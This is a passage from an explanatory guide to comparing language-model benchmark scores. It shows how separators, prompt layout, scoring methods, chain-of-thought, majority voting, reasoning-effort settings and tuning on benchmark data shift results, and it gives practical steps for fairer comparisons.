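| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon-40B comes first under the Harness, 3.9 points ahead of LLaMA-65B. It is third under the other two programs, at least 6.6 points behind LLaMA-65B. Falcon-7B comes last under the original program, scoring about as well as guessing, and fifth under the Harness. The two programs that mark letters give every model scores within 2.4 points of each other, although one ignores all other words and the other does not. Five examples may have been enough to get these models to answer with a letter.

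Hugging Face attributed the gap to the scoring method, but leaderboard users in the discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* traced LLaMA's low scores to a fault in how the Harness split questions and answers into tokens. One user reported that LLaMA-65B reached 63.7% once the fault was fixed. The 14.8 points that LLaMA-65B lost may therefore come partly from this bug and partly from the scoring rule, and Hugging Face's comparison cannot separate the two. Another program mentioned in the thread, which marked generated answers, gave Falcon-40B only 49%. Hugging Face then updated the leaderboard with a Harness version that resembles the original program.

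### The character between examples

A line break usually separates the examples in a prompt. Su and colleagues tested the line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols as separators, changing nothing else in the prompt. They ran the models on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Scores on MMLU varied widely with the separator.

| Model | Highest MMLU score | Lowest MMLU score | Difference in points |
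|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (ampersand) | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (exclamation mark) | 41.5% (hash) | 23.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% (exclamation mark) | 30.8% (question mark) | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% (exclamation mark) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (at sign) | 33.0% (question mark) | 45.6 |

These figures are from the paper's summary. In the detailed results, Qwen scores 40.1% with a dollar sign, so its true spread is about 25 points.

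Su and colleagues conclude that a tester can put any model in the lead by changing one character, the separator. Their detailed MMLU results support this only if different models can be given different separators. When the three small models share a separator, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 separators, Gemma leads with five, and Llama never leads. One of Gemma's five is the line break, the most ordinary choice, with which it beats Qwen by 1.6 points.

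They also conclude that size does not make a model more robust. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion weights narrowed Llama's spread on two of the three benchmarks, from 18.3 to 16.1 points on MMLU and from 5.8 to 2.6 on ARC-Challenge, but widened it from 29.1 to 40.0 on CommonsenseQA. Adding examples did not solve the problem either. On the bank messages, the small Llama scored from about 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples, and it remained sensitive to the separator from two examples to ten.

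GPT-4o's spread needs more caution. OpenAI's interface did not give access to the probabilities, so Su and colleagues extracted the answer from GPT-4o's text, using a filter they rewrote after the original one failed. GPT-4o scored between 61.0% and 78.6% with 28 of the separators. It scored lower only with the colon (48.9%) and the question mark, and the paper does not show how many of the answers counted as wrong with those two were actually wrong and how many the filter missed.

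The reason separators matter so much is only partly clear. When Su and colleagues gave the small Llama a list of keys and values and asked for the value of one key, its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. The model gave 25% more attention to the right key when the separator was a line break rather than a space. Attention is the weight a model places on each earlier token when it computes the next one. The line break was by far the most common of the separators the researchers counted in a public set of training data for instruction-following models, so familiarity may explain part of the effect.

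They recommend naming the separator in the instruction, for example by stating that the questions are "separated by" a hash. This raised the average score over all separators for every model they tried it on. Qwen's average on MMLU went from 49.7% to 63.9%, and the small Llama's on CommonsenseQA went from 29.9% to 57.8%. It did not reliably narrow the spread. Qwen's spread on MMLU shrank to 15.7 points, but the large Llama's stayed at about 16 and the small Llama's on CommonsenseQA grew from 29 points to 46. Testers who name the separator therefore still have to check whether the choice of separator affects the score.

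One result in the paper's appendix shows much less sensitivity to the separator. Su and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Llama on a general set of instructions and repeated the MMLU test, and the model scored between 57.0% and 58.1% with each of the 30 separators. They present this run only as the baseline for another experiment, but it suggests that the sensitivity depends heavily on a model's training and on the test setup. They had not designed that setup to get the best score from any model.

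### Wording, labels and the order of examples

Researchers knew about this kind of sensitivity well before the separator study, which reviews the earlier work. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues found that changing label names or prompt phrasing could shift scores by up to 30%, and that correcting the model's probabilities removed part of the effect. In 2022, Lu and colleagues showed that reordering the same examples could change scores greatly, and that the best order often differed between models. In 2024, Sclar and colleagues reported that formatting alone could move scores by up to 76 points on some tasks. Also in 2024, Bertsch and colleagues found that order mattered much less when the prompt contained hundreds of examples. All of these results are for models that are now old.

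Tests of newer open models still find that the setup has a large effect on scores. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, ran 12 instruction-following models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 setups, varying the order of the options, the format of the prompt and the scoring method. None of the prompts contained examples. Google's gemma4-31b scored between 31% and 89%. Four models came first under at least one setup, though two of them did so under only one setup each, with leads of one and three questions.

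Two models won the other 24 setups. With options labelled A to D, gemma4-31b came first in every order of the options, except under one differently worded instruction. With digits as labels, qwen3-14b came first in every order. Their median winning margins were 181.5 and 98.5 questions respectively, or about five and three points, similar to many headline improvements.

Parupudi found that the scoring method had the largest effect, ahead of the prompt format and the option order. Only two of the 26 setups used probabilities instead of generated text, and gemma4-31b fell to ninth and tenth place in those two. Both gave the same result for any order of the options, which suggests that the models never saw the options side by side. These setups may therefore measure something different from the usual test, and a reader who considers them unsuitable for chat models should expect a smaller effect.

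Small models can also be sensitive to the position of the instruction. Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the instruction and the list of labels to the front of the prompt, before the text. On two classification tests, one of news items and one of film-review sentences, the scores of their five main models fell by 6 to 47 points. On two benchmarks with longer reasoning questions, the changes were small, and some scores rose while others fell. Among the ten models they tested, which had 1 to 8 billion weights, size did not predict robustness well.

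Many of the largest score differences between templates occur because the marking program cannot read the answers. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) put the same questions into five templates, one of which required answers in JSON, a strict data format. Averaged over seven tasks, the gap between the best and worst template was 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76.3 points for Microsoft's Phi-4. Phi-4 usually wrapped its JSON in formatting marks that the instructions forbade, and the program could read only 2.8% of its answers. Mehta also limited every answer to 24 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning in the template that asked for it, so some of these failures probably come from the limit.

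The strongest models' scores often vary much less with the prompt. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three prompts: the bare question, a prompt that cast the model as an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and an instruction to reply with one letter. The scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 changed by at most 0.2 points between prompts. Both scored about 98%, which left little room to improve, but QwQ-32B's score was just as stable at 93%. None of the prompts contained solved examples.

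The same study shows that chance differences in scores can easily look like sensitivity to the prompt. On a single test of 77 questions, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% under the three prompts, but on the 1,037 questions it scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%.

Stable results across prompts on one task don't guarantee stable results on another. GPT-5.4 failed with LegalBench's few-shot prompt, even though changes of wording had not affected the older GPT-5 on the law school test. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) measured how well five models followed long lists of instructions in different layouts. Two Claude models and two Qwen models stayed within about 2.5 points of their plain-text scores, while Gemini Flash dropped by 18 points when the list had 40 instructions and was written as prose. Averaging the five models' scores would have hidden Gemini Flash's sensitivity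 to layout.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Some tables also mix two kinds of model that need different prompts. A base model has had only pretraining, which teaches it to continue text. An instruction-tuned model has also been trained on pairs of requests and good replies. Developers format these pairs with a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins, and they adjust the weights only to improve the reply.

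Because of this difference, a base model's output may not be an attempt at the right answer. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas point out in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* that textbooks often print a wrong answer after "Answer:" and then explain the mistake. A base model that does the same continues the text well but gets the question wrong. Solved examples reduce this ambiguity, since a prompt with five correct answers makes a sixth more likely. For an instruction-tuned model, the chat template signals that a correct answer is expected, and the model usually does best when the prompt uses that template.

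Examples do not help every base model. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compared zero-shot and few-shot prompts on five base models and two benchmarks, the school arithmetic of GSM8K and a set of medical calculations. The paper concludes that examples benefit base models, but its figures show five gains and five losses. Llama-3B gained 17 points on arithmetic and lost 16 on the medical problems.

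A table that uses the same zero-shot prompt for base and instruction-tuned models tends to understate the base models' abilities, as with the DeepSeek base model whose programming scores stayed near zero without an example. Giving each model a suitable prompt is fairer, but the difference between their scores then combines the effects of pretraining, instruction tuning and the prompt. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, give an idea of how much instruction tuning contributes. They tested 95 models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, ending the prompt with "the correct answer is:" for base models and "what is the correct answer?" for instruction-tuned ones. They also turned every option into a statement and checked which one each model assigned the highest probability, with no question or instruction.

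Instruction tuning hardly changed the results on the statements but clearly raised prompted accuracy. Bondielli and colleagues infer that it mainly teaches a model to turn what it has already learned into the requested answer. This fits the evidence, although statement probabilities also depend on wording and are an imperfect measure of knowledge. An instruction-tuned model's lead over a base model is therefore weak evidence of better pretraining. Comparisons of pretraining should use only base models, and a table that has to include both types should label each row as base or instruction-tuned.

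### Equalizing the layout and reporting the spread

A tester who can rerun both models can deal with most of these problems in five steps.

1. **Fix the shared choices.** Use the same test questions, the same examples in the same order, the same separator, option order and option labels, the same position for the instruction, and the same scoring method. Let only the chat template and the closing words differ, where a model needs them to, and publish both prompts in full.
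2. **Read the raw answers before comparing scores.** Count how many the program could not interpret, and repair the program if one model has many more than the other. Keep the full text, so that others can mark it again.
3. **Write down a list of layouts before running any of them.** Picking the best layout after seeing labelled results is a form of benchmark-specific tuning. Start with the choices that have moved scores most. Two scoring methods, two styles of option label and three orders of the examples make 12 layouts, which is within the range of 5 to 30 that the studies above used.
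4. **Use enough questions.** *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that with 50 arithmetic problems, the prompt that most often ranked first did so in only about 40% of runs.
5. **Report more than one number per model.** Give the average, the lowest and highest scores, the number of layouts, the share of readable answers, and how often each model came out ahead. The gap between lowest and highest can only grow as a tester adds layouts, so it means little without their number.

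Testers who use a single prompt layout for every model will usually favour one of the models without intending to. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found that the same template was best for different models on only about 30% of datasets.

The separator study shows the difference that this kind of report makes. A table based on the line break alone would put Gemma-2-9B ahead of Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, by 54.0% to 52.5%. Over all 30 separators, Qwen averages 49.7%, with scores from 40.1% to 65.0%, and Gemma averages 43.4%, with scores from 30.8% to 60.2%. The two ranges overlap heavily, but when both prompts use the same separator, Qwen scores higher in 25 of the 30 cases.

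## Checking how much reasoning the model was allowed

Two models given the same prompt can write very different amounts before they answer. One may reply with a single number, while another writes pages of working or gives the most common answer from 40 attempts. On mathematics benchmarks, the amount of written reasoning can change the same model's score by about fifty points, so readers need to know how much reasoning produced each score in a comparison.

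### How written steps change the computation

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* illustrates the technique with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the solved example in the prompt showed only a final answer. When the example also showed the working, the model wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

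A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. To answer directly, it has to subtract and add within the computation that produces the answer. Writing out the steps lets it spread the work over dozens of tokens and do one operation at a time, and each intermediate result becomes part of its input for the next step.

The Google researchers who introduced chain-of-thought prompting tested whether something simpler explained its gains. On GSM8K, LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion weights, scored 6.5% with direct answers and 14.3% with chain-of-thought prompting. It scored 6.4% when prompted to write a row of dots before the answer, which gave it extra tokens without content. It scored 6.1% when it answered first and reasoned afterwards, and 5.4% when it wrote only an equation before answering. The gain therefore depended on both the content of the reasoning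 steps and their placement before the answer.

The effect of chain-of-thought prompting also depended on the size of the model and the difficulty of the problem. The prompting lowered the GSM8K score of the 8-billion-weight version of PaLM, another Google model, from 4.9% to 4.1%, but raised that of the 540-billion-weight version from 17.9% to 56.9%. On problems that need a single operation, the larger version scored 94.1% with or without chain-of-thought prompting. On MultiArith, whose problems need several operations, the prompting raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

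### A prompt against a trained verifier

PaLM's 56.9% on GSM8K was a new state of the art. The previous record, 55%, belonged to a system that OpenAI had built from GPT-3 specifically for this benchmark. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, describe how they made it:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 7,500 training problems with written solutions.
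2. They had the fine-tuned model write 100 solutions to each training problem, and marked a solution as correct if it ended in the right answer.
3. They trained a second model, the verifier, on the marked solutions to estimate how likely a solution is to be correct.

For each test problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions, using a calculator for the arithmetic, and the system submitted the one that the verifier rated highest. PaLM wrote one solution for each problem without a calculator, after a prompt with eight problems that the Google researchers had solved by hand.

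| System | Training problems | Solutions per question | Calculator | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, fine-tuned | 7,500 | 1 | yes | 35% |
| GPT-3 175B, fine-tuned, with verifier | 7,500 | 100 | yes | 55% |
| GPT-3 175B, chain-of-thought prompt | none | 1 | no | 46.9% |
| PaLM 540B, direct answers | none | 1 | no | 17.9% |
| PaLM 540B, chain-of-thought prompt | none | 1 | no | 56.9% |

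PaLM beat the verifier system by 1.9 points, or about 25 of the 1,319 test questions, which could easily be chance. PaLM also had about three times as many weights as GPT-3. Its record is therefore weak evidence that a prompt works better than a trained verifier. The third row is more informative, because GPT-3 scored higher with eight worked examples than after fine-tuning on 7,500 problems. However, OpenAI had probably given the prompted version instruction training in the meantime.

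The largest effect in the table came from adding the working to PaLM's eight example problems. This raised its score by 39 points without any change to the weights or the problems. PaLM would have been 37 points behind the record if tested with direct answers. The fine-tuned systems also depended on written steps. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-3, with 6 billion weights, to give only the final answer, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

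### What majority voting added

Two months after the PaLM result, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) replaced the single solution with a majority vote over 40. Voting works because wrong solutions tend to reach different answers. Suppose 16 of the 40 solutions to a problem reach the right answer, and the other 24 are spread over a dozen wrong answers with at most five votes each. The vote is right even though most solutions are wrong. Voting does not help if the model keeps making the same mistake.

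On GSM8K, voting raised PaLM's score from 56.5% to 74.4%, a gain more than nine times as large as its lead over the verifier system. A version of GPT-3 trained on code also gained 17.9 points, reaching 78.0%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the solution made no real difference. The gains were smaller on tests with less calculation. PaLM gained 3.5 points on ARC-Challenge's science questions and 1.7 on CommonsenseQA, the everyday reasoning test.

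Voting requires no training data, but it multiplies the amount of text the model writes by the number of votes. It also requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or option letters. Comparing a voted score with a single-answer score has the same problem as Gemini's image results.

### Where written reasoning helps

Chain-of-thought prompting helps mainly on symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin et al., 2024) collected every comparison between chain-of-thought and direct answers at three 2024 conferences, 1,218 results from 110 papers. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking the state of an object), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, models averaged 56.8 with chain-of-thought and 56.1 without.

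Sprague and colleagues then ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves and saw the same pattern. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain from chain of thought came from questions where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. This fits Gemini Ultra's MMLU results, where a plain vote over 32 chains of thought added only one point.

They explain the pattern by dividing a problem into a plan and its execution. For a word problem, the plan is the equations and the execution is solving them. Written steps help mainly with execution, and a model does better still when a separate program solves its equations. A commonsense question, such as where on a river one could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day, has no equations to solve, so writing more text helps little.

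The meta-analysis relies on the prompts and marking programs of 110 papers. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) instead tested eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, using the same answer-format instruction and the same program to read the answers throughout. Eight models that were not set to reason averaged 48.3% when asked only for the answer letter. Asking them to think step by step added 4.4 points, and four more elaborate ways of asking for reasoning added between 3.9 and 4.7. The differences between these five techniques were no larger than chance would produce.

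Four other models had been trained to reason at length before answering. Five techniques each changed these models' average score by at most 0.51 points in either direction. Another, which has the model write a background document and then answer from it, lowered the average by 2.95 points.

Average effects can hide differences between models. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, tested seven models with downloadable weights on four benchmarks, using three prompts: zero-shot, chain-of-thought, and chain-of-thought with examples. The models' ranking changed with the prompt. A 25-billion-parameter Gemma model had the highest score, 77.6%, with the zero-shot prompt. A much smaller Gemma model scored 75.8% with the chain-of-thought prompt that included examples.

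### Direct answers that contain reasoning

To estimate how much written reasoning adds, researchers compare the model's score with its score when it answers directly. They usually get the direct-answer score by asking for the answer alone. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing prevented the model from writing out its reasoning anyway.

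One study tested how much this matters on 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion weights. Each model answered every question in three ways. The table shows one Qwen model's replies to a problem about dividing by a fraction.

| Condition | Instruction | Longest reply allowed | Reply to the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Think step by step | 3,072 tokens | 218 tokens, right |
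| Requested answer | Give only the final answer, without any working | 1,024 tokens | 84 tokens with working, right |
| Forced answer | The same, but the researchers write the start of the model's answer | 16 tokens | 12 tokens, wrong |

A model's gain is its chain-of-thought score minus its direct-answer score. Each model has two gains, one measured against requested direct answers and one against forced ones. Because small changes in the prompt can change scores, Ariel and colleagues averaged each gain over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates. They used GSM8K, 398 competition problems from MATH-500, and the logic and language tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. They set aside a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages, until they had finished analysing the others.

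A requested answer counted as long if it exceeded 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers. The share of long answers, which Ariel and colleagues call w, averaged 43% on GSM8K, 43% on MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K it ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others. In a further test on the mathematics problems, the models were forbidden to do any working "under any circumstances", but they still gave long answers a third of the time.

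Not every long answer contains reasoning. A language model checked a sample of 2,525 replies for reasoning steps. It agreed with two human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. It found a reasoning step in at most 1% of the short answers, but in 63% of the long ones on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500. Most of the long answers without one only added text, such as a restatement of the question.

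### Correcting for hidden reasoning

If long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as accurate as forced answers, the size of the distortion follows from w. Let C be a model's chain-of-thought score, F its forced score and R its requested score. Then R is a mixture of the other two:

R = w × C + (1 − w) × F

Subtracting this from C gives the gain against requested answers:

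C − R = (1 − w) × (C − F)

So if a model writes out its reasoning on most questions even when asked for the answer alone, comparing chain-of-thought with those requested answers shows only a small part of its gain. Ariel and colleagues ran Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba and the most accurate in their study, with its reasoning mode switched off. On MATH-500, it still gave long answers to 79% of the questions when asked for the answer alone. Its accuracy was 16.0 points higher with chain-of-thought than with forced answers, so the formula predicts a gain of 16.0 × (1 − 0.79), or about 3.4 points, over its requested answers. The measured gain was 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.9. This small gain understates how much the model benefits from written reasoning, because it was usually reasoning in both conditions.

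Models differ in how often they write long answers when asked to answer directly, so the choice of baseline can change which model gains more from chain-of-thought. For example, two models might both score 80% with chain-of-thought. Model A scores 30% when forced to answer directly, and writes long answers to 80% of requests for a direct answer. Its gain is 50 points over the forced baseline and about 10 over the requested one. Model B scores 50% when forced and writes long answers to 10% of such requests, so its gains are 30 and about 27 points.

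Among the real models, changing the baseline reversed the order of about a fifth of the pairs on each of the three main benchmarks. The share was highest on MATH-500, at 21%, and lowest on BIG-Bench Hard, at 18%. Changing only the prompt template reversed 4% to 8% of pairs. Some reversals involved models with nearly equal gains, but on MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains differed by more than five points under both baselines also reversed.

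These reversals affect which model gains more from reasoning, but not which model scores higher when both reason. They matter most when a paper claims that a new model or prompting method benefits unusually from written reasoning. On MATH-500, larger models gained more than smaller ones in seven of eight model series when the baseline was requested answers, but in only four when it was forced answers. The main finding of Sprague and colleagues held under both baselines. Symbolic tasks in BIG-Bench Hard gained 14.5 points more than language tasks under one baseline and 18.2 points more under the other.

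Multiplying by 1 − w did not always correct the order. The next table shows how many pairs the forced baseline orders differently from the requested baseline, before and after the correction. Strict scoring accepts only correct answers in the required format, while content scoring also accepts correct answers in other formats.

| Benchmark and scoring | Pairs | Reversed before correction | Reversed after correction |
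|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, strict | 406 | 84 | 24 |
| GSM8K, strict | 406 | 83 | 48 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, strict | 378 | 68 | 70 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, content | 378 | 85 | 47 |
| HotpotQA, content | 406 | 84 | 88 |

On BIG-Bench Hard, many short answers failed strict scoring because they lacked the required box, which the formula does not account for. On HotpotQA, the correction failed altogether. Many right answers there are long names, so a reply of more than 16 tokens often contains no reasoning. Chain-of-thought also added a median of only 0.7 points, so small errors were enough to change the order.

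### Why five examples appeared to lower the score

The two baselines also gave opposite results for five-shot prompting on GSM8K. Ariel and colleagues put five solved problems in the prompt, showing only their final answers. Average accuracy fell by 5.67 points when the models were free to write at length and rose by 2.87 points when they had to answer directly.

The examples showed short answers, and the models imitated them, so the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. In the first comparison, the models lost the benefit of reasoning they had done without being asked, and this loss outweighed whatever they learned from the examples. In the second, they had no room to reason with or without examples, so the small gain is closer to the effect of the examples. A table that lists a zero-shot score beside a five-shot score may therefore be comparing answers written with reasoning to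 answers written without it.

The right baseline depends on how the model will be used. A team that will ask a model for short answers and accept whatever it writes should measure gains against requested answers. Ariel and colleagues estimated the effect of choosing the wrong baseline for a team that can use chain-of-thought with only a third of its models. If the team selected those models by their gains over forced answers but then ran its models with requested answers, it lost 8.8 points per selected model on GSM8K and 13.1 on MATH-500, compared with selecting by gains over requested answers.

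Forced answers can mislead as well. One Qwen model almost never wrote long answers, yet its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.2% to 50.7% when the researchers began its reply for it. The study also covers only four English-language benchmarks and one answer format. The proportion of reversals may differ elsewhere, but the check is easy to copy because it requires only the lengths of the answers.

### Reasoning models and effort settings

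Developers now train their leading models to reason before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. Users can usually choose an effort level, which sets roughly how many tokens the model may use for reasoning. The reasoning is often hidden from the user. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off.

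In 2020, "zero-shot" described a model that received an instruction and usually replied with a few words. It can now also describe a model that wrote thousands of tokens before answering. Ariel and colleagues ran eight open models, seven of them from the Qwen family, on the same zero-shot prompts with and without their built-in reasoning modes.

| Average of eight models | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
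| Forced answer | 43.1% | 39.6% |
| Requested answer | 56.6% | 53.3% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 95.5% | 90.2% |
| Built-in reasoning, up to 30,720 tokens | 84.6% | 85.5% |

All four rows are zero-shot and come from the same weights. The last row is lower than the third partly because some models reached the limit before finishing, and an unfinished answer counted as wrong. When Ariel and colleagues limited the built-in reasoning to 3,072 tokens, the MATH-500 average fell from 85.5% to 51.7%, so the models needed more than 3,072 tokens to reach the right answer on about a third of these problems.

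A model may still write out its reasoning when its reasoning mode is off. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model with 284 billion weights, wrote visible reasoning in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions with the mode off. Such reasoning was most common on open-ended questions and rarest on yes-or-no questions. Stricter instructions to give only the answer reduced it but lowered accuracy on open-ended tasks by about 15 points on average.

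The effort setting affects some models more than others. Preet and colleagues checked their logs and kept only the models that produced no reasoning tokens when told not to reason. At their medium setting, a limit of 8,192 reasoning tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gained 12.74 points and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gained 2.10. They excluded GPT-5 because it reasoned on 18.2% of the questions without being asked, using an average of 1,369 tokens on each of those.

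Raising the limit mattered much less than switching reasoning on. Raising it from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added 0.5 to 2.1 points, because the models used only 7% to 20% of the larger allowance. At the lower limit, Claude Sonnet 4 used 406 tokens per question and scored the same as it had without reasoning. These are multiple-choice questions, which often need little working. The drop in MATH-500 scores under a tighter limit shows that a larger allowance can help far more on harder problems.

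### Comparing scores at equal effort or equal cost

Preet and colleagues also report scores for GPT-5.4 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which answered the same 4,348 questions. The scores show how much results depend on the setting.

| Setting | GPT-5.4 | Llama 4 Maverick | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 at medium effort, Llama without reasoning | 73.94% | 63.55% | GPT-5.4 by 10.4 |
| Both without reasoning | 61.20% | 63.55% | Llama by 2.4 |
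| GPT-5.4 at medium effort, Llama with a chain-of-thought prompt (estimate) | 73.94% | about 68% | GPT-5.4 by about 6 |

A launch table would probably show the first row. GPT-5.4's lead disappears in the second row, which removes its reasoning (about 590 tokens per question on average). The third row is a rough estimate that assumes Llama would gain 4.4 points from a chain-of-thought prompt, the average gain for the eight non-reasoning models, including Llama.

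The fairest row depends on the claim. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 to make good use of extra tokens, so a comparison with reasoning switched off leaves out an ability that customers pay for. The first row is most useful to someone who wants the most accurate answers and does not mind the extra tokens, or the third if they are willing to write a better prompt for Llama. The second is most useful to someone who needs short, fast replies. The first row does not show that GPT-5.4 has more knowledge than Llama, since GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower without reasoning. The second row is not strictly a comparison without reasoning, because the log check covered only GPT-5.4's hidden reasoning tokens, not any working that either model wrote in its visible reply.

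Models run at the same effort label can differ in cost. At the same medium limit, average use of reasoning tokens ranged from 590 for GPT-5.4 to 1,611 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and developers' own effort labels may not correspond to the same limits. Cost per question is a more reliable measure. It is the number of input tokens times the input price, plus the number of output tokens, including hidden reasoning, times the output price. If the model votes over several answers, the output tokens of every answer count. A vote over 40 solutions of 200 tokens each uses 8,000 output tokens, more than 13 times GPT-5.4's average reasoning at the medium limit.

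Sprague and colleagues argue that a fair test of chain-of-thought should give direct answering the same amount of computation, for example by combining the answers to several prompts. The same principle applies to comparing models. A tester who can run both models should record accuracy and cost per question at every effort setting and compare the models at similar costs. If one model is more accurate at every cost, the result does not depend on the setting. If the more accurate model changes with cost, the better choice depends on the budget, and a single score for each model cannot represent the comparison.

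Sometimes one result from each model is enough for a comparison. At medium effort, GPT-5.4 scored 73.94% and the older GPT-5 scored 73.02%, and GPT-5.4 used fewer reasoning tokens. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but GPT-5 did not score higher even with more reasoning tokens, so the difference in tokens cannot be hiding an advantage for the older model. Published tables, such as OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra, rarely include enough information for this check. If a table gives neither the effort setting nor the token count, a ten-point lead over a model that did not reason could come entirely from the reasoning allowance, as it did for GPT-5.4 and Llama.

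## Checking what was tuned on the benchmark's own data

A score may also be higher because the developer made more use of the benchmark's own labelled data (questions with known answers). Results tables usually mark a score only as "few-shot" or "fine-tuned", but the use of labelled data varies more than these two labels show.

| Degree of tuning | What the developer does | Labelled data behind the score | Do the weights change? |
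|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples | Puts the same few solved questions in every prompt | Only those examples | No |
| Chosen prompt | Tries several wordings and numbers of examples, and keeps the best | The examples and the questions used for choosing | No |
| Retrieved examples | Searches the training set for solved questions similar to each test question | The whole training set | No |
| Automatic prompt optimization | Has a program write many prompts, score them on labelled questions and improve the best | Every question used for scoring | No |
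| Training on the training set | Adjusts the weights by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | The whole training set | Yes |
| Training on look-alike questions | Collects or generates questions that resemble the test, and trains on them | No fixed limit | Yes |

The first four degrees of tuning don't change the model's weights, so results from any of them can be labeled "few-shot". But a prompt with retrieved examples, such as Medprompt's, draws on the whole training set just as a fine-tuned model does. Training on data that resembles the benchmark is the hardest to detect, because the developer can truthfully say that the model never trained on the benchmark itself. Contamination is a separate problem from these forms of tuning.

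### Labels spent on choosing the prompt

The developer of a five-shot prompt may have used hundreds of other labelled examples to choose it. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) call this "tuned" few-shot learning in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*. In "true" few-shot learning, the developer has only the examples that go into the prompt. By this definition, GPT-3's results were tuned, since Brown and colleagues tried different phrasings and numbers of examples to raise its validation accuracy.

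Perez and colleagues measured the difference on LAMA, a benchmark in which a model completes factual sentences such as "The birthplace of Dante was". They tested nine models with 82 million to 175 billion weights, using five examples and about 12 candidate wordings for each of 41 types of fact. They chose a wording by cross-validation, which needs no extra labels. They left out each of the five examples in turn, measured the probability the model gave its answer when prompted with the other four, and kept the wording with the best average.

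This method beat a random choice only slightly. The wordings it chose scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones, which Perez and colleagues identified using many held-out questions. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, against 9% for a random pick. Part of this gap in scores may be luck, because picking the best of a dozen wordings on a limited sample favors lucky ones. Still, the gap is as large as many headline improvements.

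Perez and colleagues argue that labelled examples used to choose prompts or other settings should count toward the total number behind a result. For example, if a developer picks a 64-example prompt using 1,000 development questions, the score depends on 1,064 labelled questions. The fair comparison is with a model fine-tuned on all 1,064, since the developer could have trained on them instead.

### What fine-tuning can teach

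Fine-tuning on a benchmark's training set can raise the test score by teaching the model the answer format, the frequency of each answer, shortcuts that happen to work on this dataset, or the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Only the last is a general improvement, and a tester can check for the other three first.

To check whether fine-tuning mainly taught the answer format, the tester gives the untuned model a few solved examples and marks its answers leniently. If most of the fine-tuned model's lead disappears, the training mainly taught the format. Examples in a prompt can also mainly teach the format. Min and colleagues found that models can still do well when the examples in the prompt have wrong labels, as Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) note in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*.

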